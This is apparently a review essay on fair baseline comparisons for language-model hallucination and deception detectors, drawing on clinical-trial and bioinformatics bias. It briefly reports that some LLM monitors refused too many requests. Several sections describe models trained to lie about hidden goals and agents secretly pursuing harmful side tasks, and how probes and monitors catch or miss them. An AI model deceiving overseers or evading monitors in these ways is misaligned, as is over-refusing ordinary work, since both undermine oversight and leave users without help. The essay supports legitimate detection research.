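Some baselines hardly depend on their settings. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained logistic-regression probes on three models and three datasets of ready-made true and false answers. The average AUROC was 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 at the middle layer, and 0.928 without regularisation, a penalty that stops a probe from fitting noise. Tuning has little room to help because these answers are easy to tell apart.

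Even such small differences can decide whether a new method seems useful. Lee and colleagues propose a method that combines several layers. It averaged 0.954, which is 0.013 higher than the middle-layer probe but only 0.002 higher than the best single layer. Its practical advantage is that the user does not have to know the best layer in advance. Lee and colleagues also note that several older detectors scored lower in this comparison than in their published results.

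New detectors can still outscore baselines on the tuning data when both are tuned equally. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) tuned four simple baselines and its new detectors on HaluEval, using the same search over classifier depth. On HaluEval, the best new detector had an average F1 of 0.82 and the best baseline had 0.78. On benchmarks that neither group had trained on, the best score in each group was 0.44.

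A small change in the median can also conceal large changes on individual models. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on more varied examples, and its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Scores for individual models moved by about 0.04 on average, in unpredictable directions. The score fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B but rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on the closely related Qwen 3.6 27B. In their own probe, changing the question from whether the model had lied to whether it had been honest lowered the median only from 0.82 to 0.79, but lowered the score on DeepSeek-V3.2 by 0.14. Such a choice could therefore create or hide a substantial lead in a paper that tests only one model.

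### Comparing detectors on equal budgets

These studies changed different settings, used different data and mostly tested one or two baselines, so their results can't be combined to estimate how much tuning typically changes results. To measure that, researchers would need to give every method the same tuning budget and publish it. For example, each detector could get 20 trials on the same labelled validation set, starting with its published settings and with the same limit on computation, followed by one run on the test set.

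The researchers would publish the result of every trial, so readers could see how the new method's lead changes as the baseline gets 1, 5 or 20 tuning trials. Weak tuning explains the lead if it mostly disappears with more trials, but critics of weak baselines would need another explanation if it hardly changes. The test data should come from datasets that the new method's developers have never used.

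The test sets would also have to be large. If a test set has 250 failures and 250 non-failures, both detectors have AUROCs near 0.75, and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error of the difference between the AUROCs is about 0.015. A lead of 0.03 would then be barely statistically significant, and several of the effects described above are smaller than that.

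## Strong methods missing from the comparisons

Researchers can tune every baseline carefully, with equal budgets, and still leave out the method that would have performed best. The missing method may be a probe trained on labelled answers, a judgement by another language model, a simple measure of word overlap or token probability, or, for classifiers, the probability of the top choice.

### A probe from 2023

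SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, trains a classifier on a model's activations at one layer, using answers labelled true or false. In its simplest form the classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies the activations *h* by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and turns the result into a probability:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

SAPLMA takes little compute to run. *PARALLAX* reports that, once the activations are available, SAPLMA takes 111 milliseconds per answer and the study's own probe, DRIFT, takes 1.2 seconds. SelfCheckGPT needs ten more passes through the model. SAPLMA's main requirement is labels, about 400 for HaluBench.

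Including SAPLMA in the comparison greatly reduced DRIFT's lead. On HaluBench answers with Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT scored 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911, a lead of 0.004. Without SAPLMA, DRIFT would have led the next supervised method, HaMI, by about 0.04 and the best existing label-free methods by about 0.24. Over twelve models, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.879 on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA beat DRIFT on eleven of the twelve models, averaging 0.706 against 0.669.

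In *PARALLAX*, SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval, while DRIFT scored 0.96. Researchers who tested only that dataset would have concluded that SAPLMA was useless. But Lee and colleagues got 0.930 from SAPLMA on the dialogue part of HaluEval, with about 16,000 training examples instead of 400. *PARALLAX* also built SAPLMA as a logistic regression, whereas Lee and colleagues used a small neural network, so the two studies did not test quite the same baseline.

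Lee and colleagues make the broadest case for simple probes. Their logistic regression averaged 0.952 at the best layer, while CLAP, a newer method that learns how to combine layers, averaged 0.928 on the same ready-made answers. Three other recent methods averaged much lower scores than these two: TSV (0.710), HaloScope (0.606) and ICR Probe (0.578).

All four methods were built for answers that the model generates itself, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they ran them outside that setting. The comparison with CLAP is still the most informative, because they trained CLAP with its official code on the same labelled answers as the logistic regression. LLM-Check scored exactly 0.500 on all three datasets, as would a detector that gave every answer the same score, so the implementation may have failed.

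The paper attributes the success of simple probes to true and false answers differing mainly in their average activations. Scoring answers along the line between the two averages gives an AUROC of 0.834, and removing that direction from the data reduces a linear probe's AUROC to 0.499. The drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would occur with any dataset. Once both groups have the same average in the training data, the best logistic regression ignores the activations, whatever the labels mean.

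A better argument is that a neural network trained on the same layer came within 0.002 of logistic regression in every test. More complicated classifiers therefore had little room to improve on logistic regression in these data. The small gap also suggests that SAPLMA's lower average in the study, 0.919, came from its settings rather than its use of a neural network.

### Asking another model

A judge, often a large language model, needs no access to activations and can work without labelled examples, but every check requires a call to it.

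Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on 13 models they had trained to hide a behaviour. One was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, without access to the system prompts. A rating of 8 or more counted as a detection. The judge had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, and the other three detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Without the judge, the study's own "Did you lie?" probe would have come first.

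As Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, the test favours the judge, because they kept only lies that the written reasoning gave away. One model, for example, reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing it, and then did so, so a judge that read the reasoning could see the lie. The 0.82 is good evidence that judges work when models reason openly about their lies, but little evidence of how well they work when models don't.

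Chen and colleagues ran a test without that advantage, on hallucination detection. They compared a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a fixed prompt, with a smaller model, Mistral-7B, that they had fine-tuned on labelled answers. Earlier work on RAGTruth had found that judges did worse than trained detectors, and this judge also did worse on RAGTruth's questions, with an F1 of 0.617 against 0.671 for the trained detector. On the newer TRIVIA+, the judge did better, with 0.694 against 0.663.

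The length of the documents explains much of the reversal. These are the F1 scores on TRIVIA+:

| Length of source text | Judge | Fine-tuned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 characters | 0.712 | 0.725 |
| 1,000–5,000 characters | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| Over 5,000 characters | 0.621 | 0.504 |

Each RAGTruth question comes with at most about 2,800 characters of source text, so the judge's main advantage cannot show up on that dataset. Chen and colleagues credit the judge's improvement since the earlier work to better language models and a carefully written prompt. On TRIVIA+, neither adding labelled examples to the prompt nor using a tool to improve it helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so a current judge would probably do better. A paper that copies a judge's score from an older study is likely to understate this baseline.

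### Word overlap and token probabilities

Semantic entropy and word overlap start in the same way. The model answers a question several more times, and the detector measures how much the answers vary. Semantic entropy uses a second model to group answers with the same meaning, and then computes

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If four of five answers name Ortega and one names Gates, H is 0.50. If all five agree, it is 0. A word-overlap score skips the grouping and counts how many words the original answer shares with the fresh ones. It can treat "1813" and "It came out in 1813" as a disagreement, but when answers are only a word or two long, this rarely matters.

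*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compared the two on small models compressed to run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 200 trivia questions and gave five fresh answers to each. The third and fourth detectors in the table are SelfCheckGPT and the token margin, which uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the original answer.

| Detector | Extra work per question | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
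|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Five fresh answers | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| Semantic entropy | Five fresh answers and a second model | 0.691 | 0.892 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Five fresh answers and a second model | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Token margin | None | 0.718 | 0.887 |

Word overlap came first on Llama and third on Qwen, while semantic entropy went from last to first. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts" between the models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But with only four detectors, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

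The scores are also very uncertain, because Llama answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly and Qwen only five. A detector at chance would have a standard error of about 0.09 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, and the study's confidence intervals overlap on both models. The results therefore don't establish which detector is best on either model. They do show that a new method needs to beat word overlap before its authors can credit its performance to a sophisticated treatment of meaning.

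Word overlap uses the same five newly sampled answers as semantic entropy, although Mittal and Mittal describe it as needing no sampling. It avoids only the second model. The token margin takes the least compute of the three, and it did slightly better than semantic entropy on Llama and slightly worse on Qwen. On a device that cannot generate five extra answers, it is the baseline a new method needs to outperform.

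The same four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on TruthfulQA. Mittal and Mittal blame the automatic labels, which marked about 60% of the answers as correct although published accuracy for models this small is below 30%. When a score that takes little compute does poorly on a single dataset, the cause may therefore be flaws in the dataset.

Probability scores also look worse when the model did not write the answers. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, averaged 0.533 in Lee and colleagues' experiments on ready-made answers. A fluent false answer written by someone else can still be probable under the model, so this result is a poor reason to leave perplexity out of a test on a model's own answers.

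### The classifier's own confidence

An image classifier gives each possible label a raw score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*ₖ = e^*z*ₖ / Σ e^*z*ⱼ

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and it costs nothing, since the classifier computes it anyway.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether newer methods had improved on the maximum softmax probability, the baseline Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. Separate groups of researchers working on uncertainty, learned confidence scores and unusual inputs all said they wanted to catch a classifier's failures, but each group used its own tests. Jaeger and colleagues put the methods through one set of tests covering many sources of failure, and the maximum softmax probability did best overall.

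A detector of unusual inputs can be better than the maximum softmax probability at separating two sets of images and still be worse at catching wrong predictions, because classifiers label some unusual images correctly and many familiar ones incorrectly. A paper that claims to make classifiers safer therefore needs to compare its method with this baseline on detecting wrong predictions.

The result does not carry over directly to language models. A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so a low top probability means that its probability is spread across different labels, but a language model can divide its probability between several wordings of the same correct answer. In Khazem's experiments with hallucinations, the maximum softmax probability averaged only 0.53.

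### What activations add to the text

When a judge can catch lies by reading the transcript, a deception probe is useful only if it takes less compute or catches lies the judge misses. Parrack's *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost* measures the extra detection by comparing a monitor that has only the text with one that also has a probe's scores. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report that the probes' advantage was weak.

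In some datasets of Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, the system prompt instructs the model to lie about a simple fact. In others, the model conceals something that the transcript does not reveal, such as a belief about the user's gender that it acquired in training, so the text alone should not be enough to detect the lie. Existing detectors failed systematically on some kinds of lie, especially these hidden ones. Part of that failure came from the choice of layer for the benchmark's standard probe. Al Zami and colleagues later improved on that choice, so Liars' Bench may understate what activations can add.

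Goyal and colleagues used the benchmark's transcripts to measure the value of access directly. They trained small classifiers to recognise instructed lies by four models, with and without activations, and varied the number of labelled transcripts. These are the average AUROCs:

| Labelled transcripts | Without activations | With activations from one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
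| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Activations from the layer nearest the output raised the score by about 0.19 with 100 labels but by only 0.08 with 3,000. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. In this test, then, much of the benefit of activations came from reducing the need for labels.

The text classifier in this comparison is a weak baseline because it receives only compressed word counts, which cannot show whether a statement is true. Most of these lies are false answers about simple facts, which a language-model judge could check, so the advantage over a good judge would probably be smaller.

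Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used much stronger text baselines. They collected 163,016 labelled transcripts, trained probes on about 153,000 of them, and tested the probes on agents that had secretly been given a second, harmful task. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in the SHADE-Arena environments and 0.980 in the BashArena environments. The best text monitors, which read the agents' actions but not their reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976.

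These leads are small, and several choices could have affected them. The probe reads the agent's activations after a question about its conduct. In BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a more specific question because a general one caused false alarms. They also left monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main comparison because these refused too many requests. The text monitors were prompted language models, so they lacked both the probe's training examples and its access to activations. The probe's clearer advantage is that it costs far less to run than a large monitor.

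The case for activations is much stronger when the text is uninformative. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one of which was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts were structurally identical, so a text monitor could not tell them apart. The activation probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

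They also report that their probes are highly effective in Cooney and colleagues' hidden-goal setting, where earlier probes had done badly. From the earlier study alone, a reader would have concluded that judges were the only strong option there. Cooney and colleagues had themselves suggested trying probes that read several layers, as these do. However, a model trained to have a goal may represent that goal differently whether or not it is lying, so the probes could be detecting the familiar subject rather than the lie. Testing them on the same models when they admit the goal would help to show which they detect.

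### How many labels a probe needs

Researchers can reasonably defend leaving supervised probes out of a comparison. Label-free detectors are for users who have no labelled failures, perhaps because the model is new, failures are rare, or experts would have to check every answer. These users cannot train a probe that needs thousands of labelled examples, so beating one should not be a condition of publication.

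The strength of this defence depends on how many labels a useful probe needs. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used just 50 multiple-choice science questions. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from those for the right answer, then averaged the differences to get a single direction. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scoring new answers along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answers' log-probability. The procedure took under five minutes on a consumer graphics card, and the method did not pick the right answer more often when they used 100 questions instead of 50.

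The next table sets this beside the other studies. Each question in the first row has about four labelled answers.

| Study | Labelled training items | Probe | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues | About 200 answers | 0.693 | Log-probability, no labels: 0.578 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 100 transcripts | 0.92 | Text classifier, 3,000 labels: 0.90 |
| *PARALLAX*, HaluBench | 400 answers | 0.911 | Best existing label-free method: 0.67 |
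| Lee and colleagues | About 3,300 to 16,000 answers | 0.952 | Best label-free method: 0.660 |

A few hundred labels were therefore enough for a large lead in three of the four studies, and probably in the fourth. If an answer takes a minute to check, 400 labels take less than seven hours. Many companies could afford that for a chatbot that answers questions about their products. Collecting the labels would be much harder for medical answers that a specialist must check, or for failures that occur once in ten thousand responses.

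Users also need labels to find out whether a label-free detector works on their own data. With 50 failures and 50 non-failures, the standard error of the AUROC for a detector at chance is about 0.06, so a smaller test would give little information. Goyal and colleagues trained their smallest probe on the same number of labelled examples, 100. Users with enough labels to check a label-free detector can therefore usually train at least a simple probe, using cross-validation to train and test it on the same examples.

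The defence is stronger when the failures may differ from those in the training data. With all the data and access available, Goyal and colleagues' probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on other kinds. More training data often slightly lowered the second figure. The probes for Llama and Mistral were at chance on lies in which a model avoids its usual choice because the user has stated a harmful aim. Labelling errors may partly explain this, since Cooney and colleagues found some in the benchmark's harm-pressure data.

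*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* shows the same dependence on matching labels. The Apollo probe, trained with its standard recipe, averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets and scored 0.374 on one of them, in which models lie about known facts under pressure. Using 150 labelled examples from three of the datasets to choose a better training prompt raised the average only to 0.721. Probes trained on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The gap is large enough to matter, even though scores that high may partly reflect quirks of each dataset.

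A direction used to detect hallucinations can fail when only the source of the answers changes. Lee and colleagues took a direction that separated ready-made true and false answers and applied it to answers that a model had generated itself. The AUROC was 0.477. Similarly, when Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues used their direction to choose among a model's free-form answers to trivia questions, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although always choosing the best answer would have given 46.7%. These results show that users cannot count on labels from a different kind of data, but they don't rule out that a probe trained on generated answers would work.

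A paper on a label-free detector should therefore include two supervised probes. One should be trained on other datasets, as a user without labels would have to do. A label-free detector that beats this probe is probably useful. The other should be trained on 50, 100 and 400 examples from the test's own domain, to show how many labels a probe needs to beat the new method. If 50 are enough, few users will need the label-free detector. Beating a probe trained on 400 would be the paper's best result, and readers would not see it if the probe were left out.

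## What clinical trials and bioinformatics show

Medical researchers have spent decades studying what happens when the people who test a product also choose what to compare it with. Drug companies pay for many of the trials that compare their products with other companies', and whoever designs a trial picks the competing drug (the comparator), its dose and the patients. Bioinformatics, where researchers develop software for analysing biological data, is closer to machine learning because authors usually test their own methods against other people's.

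### Each company's drug wins its own trial

In 1996 researchers at Eli Lilly reported that the company's antipsychotic, olanzapine, did better than Janssen's risperidone on some measures. According to Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch*, Janssen criticised the study's methods the next day and announced its own trial. That trial's first results, released in 1998, favoured risperidone.

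Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, checked whether this was typical. They collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies. They took 30 abstracts from the sponsored trials, hid the drugs' names and doses, and asked two doctors who did not know the sponsors which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors agreed on every abstract, and judged that 27 of the 30 (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug, including 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed ones.

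If companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to believe in, that could explain a high success rate against a placebo or an old drug, but not why trials of the same two drugs contradict each other. Suppose olanzapine would beat risperidone in 70% of fair trials. Olanzapine's maker would then win 70% of its own trials, and risperidone's maker would win 30% of its own. If each company ran the same number of trials, sponsors would win half of them overall, however good either drug was. Heres and colleagues grouped 21 of the reports by drug pair and sponsor, and only three did not favour the sponsor's drug.

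Two honestly reported trials can contradict each other if they measure different things. For example, one drug may control symptoms better while the other causes less weight gain. The doctors also rated the abstracts' conclusions, not the underlying data, so some of the effect may come from wording. One abstract detailed a side effect on which the sponsor's drug did significantly better, but mentioned that drug's own side effects without significance levels.

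Larger reviews found the same tendency across medicine. The Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, analyzed 48 earlier studies and found that industry-sponsored research was more likely to report that a treatment worked and less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports similar results from a 2017 Cochrane review that covered 75 such studies and more than 8,000 trials.

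*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded by industry alone, and in 85 of 106 (80%) with mixed funding. These results could reflect bias or a good choice of drugs, and successful trials probably attract more citations. The antipsychotic trials are better evidence of bias because they compared the same drugs with each other under different sponsors.

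### Doses, routes and placebos

Heres and colleagues also read the full reports to see how the trials might have favoured the sponsor, and dose was one of the clearest ways. Studies in the mid-1990s had put the best dose of risperidone at 4–8 mg a day, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that. Several competitors' trials allowed 10 or 12 mg, while risperidone's maker used 2–6 mg in some of its trials. Trials against olanzapine often capped its dose at 15 mg a day, below the most effective dose of 20 mg.

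Timing can have a similar effect. If doctors have to raise the comparator's dose slowly, a short trial may end before the drug takes full effect. Risperidone and clozapine require slow increases but olanzapine does not, so a short trial can disadvantage the comparator unintentionally.

The choice of patients also matters. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were tested against it, and few reports said whether the trial excluded patients whom risperidone had already failed to help. Some trials used a lenient definition of "equivalent", accepting a drug with just over 60% of the comparator's effect. By roughly that standard, a detector with an AUROC of 0.68 would be equivalent to one with 0.80, because its margin above chance is 60% as large (0.18 versus 0.30).

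The antifungal drug amphotericin B had a more obvious disadvantage. Johansen and Gotzsche (1999), in *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents*, gathered trials that compared it with the newer drug fluconazole in cancer patients with weakened immune systems. Of these patients, 79% were assigned to take amphotericin B by mouth, although the body absorbs it poorly that way and oral use was not an established treatment. In trials against placebo, by contrast, 86% of patients were in studies that gave it intravenously.

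Three large trials, with 43% of the patients, also combined the results for amphotericin B with those for nystatin, which doctors already knew was ineffective in such cases. In an earlier count, Johansen and Gotzsche's *A meta-analysis that wasn't because of inappropriate trial design and reporting* put their share at 44% of 2,919 patients, or nearly 1,300 people.

Pooling the results of older drugs can hide the fact that a new drug is worse than the best of them. Suppose amphotericin B works in 80% of patients, nystatin in 60% and fluconazole, the newer drug, in 75%. If the two older drugs are given to equally large groups, their combined success rate is 70%. Fluconazole then appears five points better than the older treatments, although it is five points worse than amphotericin B.

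When Johansen and Gotzsche pooled the trials, fluconazole had similar effects to amphotericin B, which was mostly given orally, and nystatin was no better than placebo. Most of these trials therefore could not test whether fluconazole is worse than amphotericin B given properly.

A placebo is the weakest comparator. It is reasonable when no treatment exists, but when one does, beating a placebo shows only that the new drug works, not that anyone should switch to it. Using a placebo then also withholds a useful treatment from some patients. Such a trial violates the principle of equipoise, which requires real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Heres and colleagues discuss a version called the uncertainty principle, which says a patient should enter a randomised trial only if there is substantial doubt about which treatment would help that patient most. For example, they question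 a trial of weight gain that compares a drug known to have little effect on weight with one known to cause large gains.

Detector papers have counterparts to most of these devices.

| In a drug trial | Effect on the comparison | In a detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dose too high or too low | More side effects or less benefit | Unsuitable sampling temperature, or too few fresh answers |
| Oral form of a drug that works by vein | Too little of the drug is absorbed | Probe that reads a layer with little signal |
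| Results pooled with an ineffective drug | Comparator's average falls | Lead reported over the average of several baselines, some near chance |
| Placebo although a treatment exists | A win shows only that the drug works | Comparison only with guessing |
| Slow dose increases in a short trial | Trial ends before the comparator takes full effect | Limit on computation that hurts only the baseline |
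| Patients the comparator has already failed | Comparator fails again | Test items that older detectors missed |
| Lenient definition of "equivalent" | Weaker drug passes as equal | "Comparable" AUROC that is clearly lower |
| Side effects left out | Drug looks safer than it is | No figures for running time or false alarms |

The evidence for these counterparts is uneven. The choice of layer is well documented, most clearly in Al Zami and colleagues' tests of a lie-detection probe. The row about patients whom the comparator has already failed to help describes a risk and is not an established practice in detector papers.

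Equipoise applies only partly to papers on detecting model failures. The ethical argument for it doesn't apply, because no patient suffers when a paper tests a detector against a hopeless baseline. But readers still learn little from a comparison whose winner is predictable, such as one between a supervised detector and a label-free baseline.

### What can be said for the sponsors

Heres and colleagues stress that their list of faults is speculative. They could not prove that any dose or entry rule changed a result, because that would require repeating the trial without the fault. The two authors who looked for faults also knew who had sponsored each trial, unlike the doctors who rated the abstracts.

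Company trials often had better randomisation, data management and auditing than independent ones. They could also be larger, as the nine trials without company funding had only 9 to 113 patients in each group. A small independent trial may be unable to detect a difference that matters. Detector research has the same trade-off when an independent comparison uses a small test set and the developers' own comparison uses a large one.

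### Authors who judge their own methods

Software authors can produce the same pattern without a company's backing. In *The self‐assessment trap*, Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) surveyed 57 computational biology papers that assessed their own methods. None presented its method as good but not the best. Referees and journals often require authors to compare their own methods with others, and Norel and colleagues describe authors in this position as "judge, jury and executioner".

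Most of the papers that reported the best performance used only one or two measures. When a paper used more than two, its method usually did not win on every one. Norel and colleagues take this as evidence of selective reporting, but winning on every measure also gets harder as measures are added. If the measures were independent, a method with an 80% chance of winning on each would win on two out of two 64% of the time, and on five out of five only 33% of the time. The pattern therefore does not prove that authors hid bad results, but it does suggest that many of the winning methods would have lost on some other measure.

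The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a genomics meeting where several speakers presented programs for aligning short reads, which are fragments of DNA sequence. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and an existing program, Bowtie, second. The writer could conclude only that Bowtie was the best. Each speaker had a motive to favour their own program, but no obvious motive to favour Bowtie over the rest.

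Readers of detector papers can do the same by ignoring the new method in each table and comparing how the other methods rank across papers. This fails if the papers all reuse the same bad settings for one baseline.

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) measured this in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*. They studied software that cleans up raw data from a chip that measures DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA. In 27 papers they found 19 pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper that introduced the newer method and in at least one later paper by people who had developed neither. Some of these later papers introduced a third method, so their authors had reason to favour that method, but not either method in the pair.

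| Unit of comparison | Newer method wins in its own paper | Newer method wins in neutral papers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate tests within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Ties count as half a win, so each figure would be about 50% if newer and older methods were equally good. In neutral comparisons, the newer methods kept roughly a third of their advantage over 50%, by either count. They were better overall, but much less reliably than their own papers implied.

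Buchka and colleagues call the study illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral. They also counted wins without measuring their size, so a newer method whose lead shrank from large to tiny would show no change. They could not calculate confidence intervals because the comparisons overlap.

### Manufacturing a gain

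Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010), in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, showed how to make a method that did not work look as if it did. The method predicted a patient's disease status from gene activity, using a public database of genes that act together, but it did not improve error rates. They then tried 12 settings (three ways of selecting genes combined with four numbers of genes) and 11 variants of the method on four datasets.

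On the smallest dataset, which had 22 patients, the original version's error rate averaged 22.3% over the 12 settings. The best setting lowered it to 15.9%, and the best variant in that setting lowered it to 12.9%. The lead then depended on the competitor, and was 26.9 percentage points over a support vector machine, a standard classifier, but only 1.7 points over a simpler version of the same technique.

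To see how much of this was real, Jelizarow and colleagues took the setting and variant that had performed best on each dataset and ran them on the other three. The last column below shows the average of those three results for each dataset.

| Dataset | Patients | Error, choices made on this dataset | Average error, choices made on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia (Golub) | 72 | 2.5% | 4.7% |
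| Leukaemia (CLL) | 22 | 12.9% | 22.5% |
| Breast cancer (Wang) | 286 | 34.2% | 36.4% |
| Prostate cancer (Singh) | 102 | 7.8% | 13.6% |

On the smallest dataset, the whole gain disappeared. At 22.5%, the method would have been behind three of its five competitors instead of ahead of them all. The largest increase came there, as would be expected from luck, though some of the difference between the columns may be real, since one setting can suit leukaemia and another breast cancer.

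The paper also explains why comparisons omit strong competitors. Authors may leave a method out because its software is hard to use, it takes too much computation, it belongs to a different family of methods, or earlier papers left it out too. All four reasons could apply to a supervised probe or a large judge in a paper about label-free detectors.

### How far a ranking can move

A study with no method of its own to promote still has to choose datasets and measures. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalysed a 2020 comparison of 13 ways to predict how long cancer patients survive. They varied four choices:

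- nine selections from the 18 datasets, including all 18;
- two performance measures;
- four ways of filling in results where a method had crashed;
- four ways of combining results across datasets.

Across 288 rankings of 13 methods, eight methods came first at least once, and four others came second at best. The Kaplan–Meier method reached third place, even though it uses no information about individual patients. Ten of the 13 methods also came last, or tied for last, at least once.

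No researcher would realistically try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated one who changes one choice at a time and keeps the changes that help a favourite method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. All but two of the 13 needed at most two changes.

The choice of measure and datasets affected the rankings most. Rankings varied less under the C-index than under the Brier score. The C-index, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the predictions, while the Brier score also depends on whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Papers that use AUROC may therefore have somewhat steadier rankings, but only if they don't choose their datasets after seeing the results. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences, because a method nearly tied with several others can move many places after a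 trivial change in score.

In the reanalysis, a reference method that used only clinical information, without the expensive molecular data, came first or second in about half of the 288 rankings. *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks* describes a similar result from a contest on breast cancer survival. Only 10 of the 28 entries that added molecular data to the clinical data beat a standard statistical model that used clinical data alone. A paper that left out that model could have presented many of the other 18 as advances.

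Three of these studies, by Buchka, Jelizarow, Nießl and their colleagues, share an author, the Munich statistician Anne-Laure Boulesteix. They use different data and designs but are not fully independent confirmations.

### Where the analogy with medicine fails

The largest difference is the time and effort needed to try again. Janssen needed about two years to answer Eli Lilly's trial. Someone who doubts a detector paper can often rerun the baseline with better settings in a day, provided the code, model and data are public. Johansen and Gotzsche could not do this. They asked the trials' authors for missing details, and of the 11 who replied, two said the manufacturer had the data and two had lost access when they changed jobs.

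Quick, cheap experiments also make the bias easier to produce. A researcher can test 20 versions of a detector in a morning and publish the best result, whereas no company can run a large drug trial 20 times. Drug trials are therefore more exposed to bias from bad design before the data come in, and detector papers are more exposed to bias from selecting results afterwards.

Medicine also has outside standards for many of its comparators. Heres and colleagues could check doses against a guideline from the American Psychiatric Association, which recommends 10–30 mg of olanzapine a day, for example. No guideline gives the correct layer for a probe on a new language model. Heres and colleagues also suggest asking a competing company what dose of its drug to use. Researchers could ask a baseline's developers for settings in the same way.

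Medicine is no help with below-chance scores, because reversing a detector's score can bring it above chance, but a drug that makes patients worse can't be reversed to make them better. Disputes about a score's native direction therefore have to be settled with evidence from detectors.

### Whether the bias requires intent

New bioinformatics methods won 95% of the comparisons in their own papers, while the figure for sponsors' drugs in the antipsychotic abstracts was 90%. The two figures measure different things, and some of the 95% reflects real progress. Still, bioinformatics researchers have no drug companies to please, so a commercial sponsor clearly isn't necessary for lopsided results.

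Biased results don't require dishonesty either. The steps that Jelizarow and colleagues followed look like ordinary research, in which people try an idea, find that it disappoints, and adjust it, often over several months. By the end they may have forgotten some of the rejected versions, so they can't correct for them. Jelizarow and colleagues believe most biased results are mistakes, and Heres and colleagues likewise describe most of the faults they found as subtle rather than deliberate.

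Authors can also overlook bugs in a competitor's code. Buchka and colleagues note this problem in bioinformatics, as Herrmann and colleagues did in machine learning. Testing on new data does not correct for it, because the bug will lower the competitor's score there too.

These are opinions about motives, and none of the studies measured intent. Norel and colleagues think some authors hide information or quietly cut corners. The pooling of amphotericin B with nystatin is also hard to explain as carelessness, because doctors already knew that nystatin did not work in these patients, and neither the trial authors nor the manufacturer gave Johansen and Gotzsche the information to clarify it. But a handicapped baseline produces the same table whether the authors were careless or dishonest. A suspiciously large lead is therefore a reason to rerun the baseline even if the authors acted in good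 faith, but it is not grounds for accusing anyone.

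## Whether shared benchmarks and reporting rules correct the problem

Rerunning a suspicious baseline corrects one paper at a time, while other remedies are meant to improve a whole field. One team can run every method on shared data, conferences can require authors to report how they ran their baselines, and authors can register predictions before an experiment. Comparisons can also be run by researchers who have no method of their own, as in the neutral studies in bioinformatics.

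### One team runs every detector

For OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues generated each model's answers once, labelled them once, and scored every detector on the same test items. Detectors that need fresh answers all used the same five. No detector therefore scored higher because it was given easier answers or more favourable labels.

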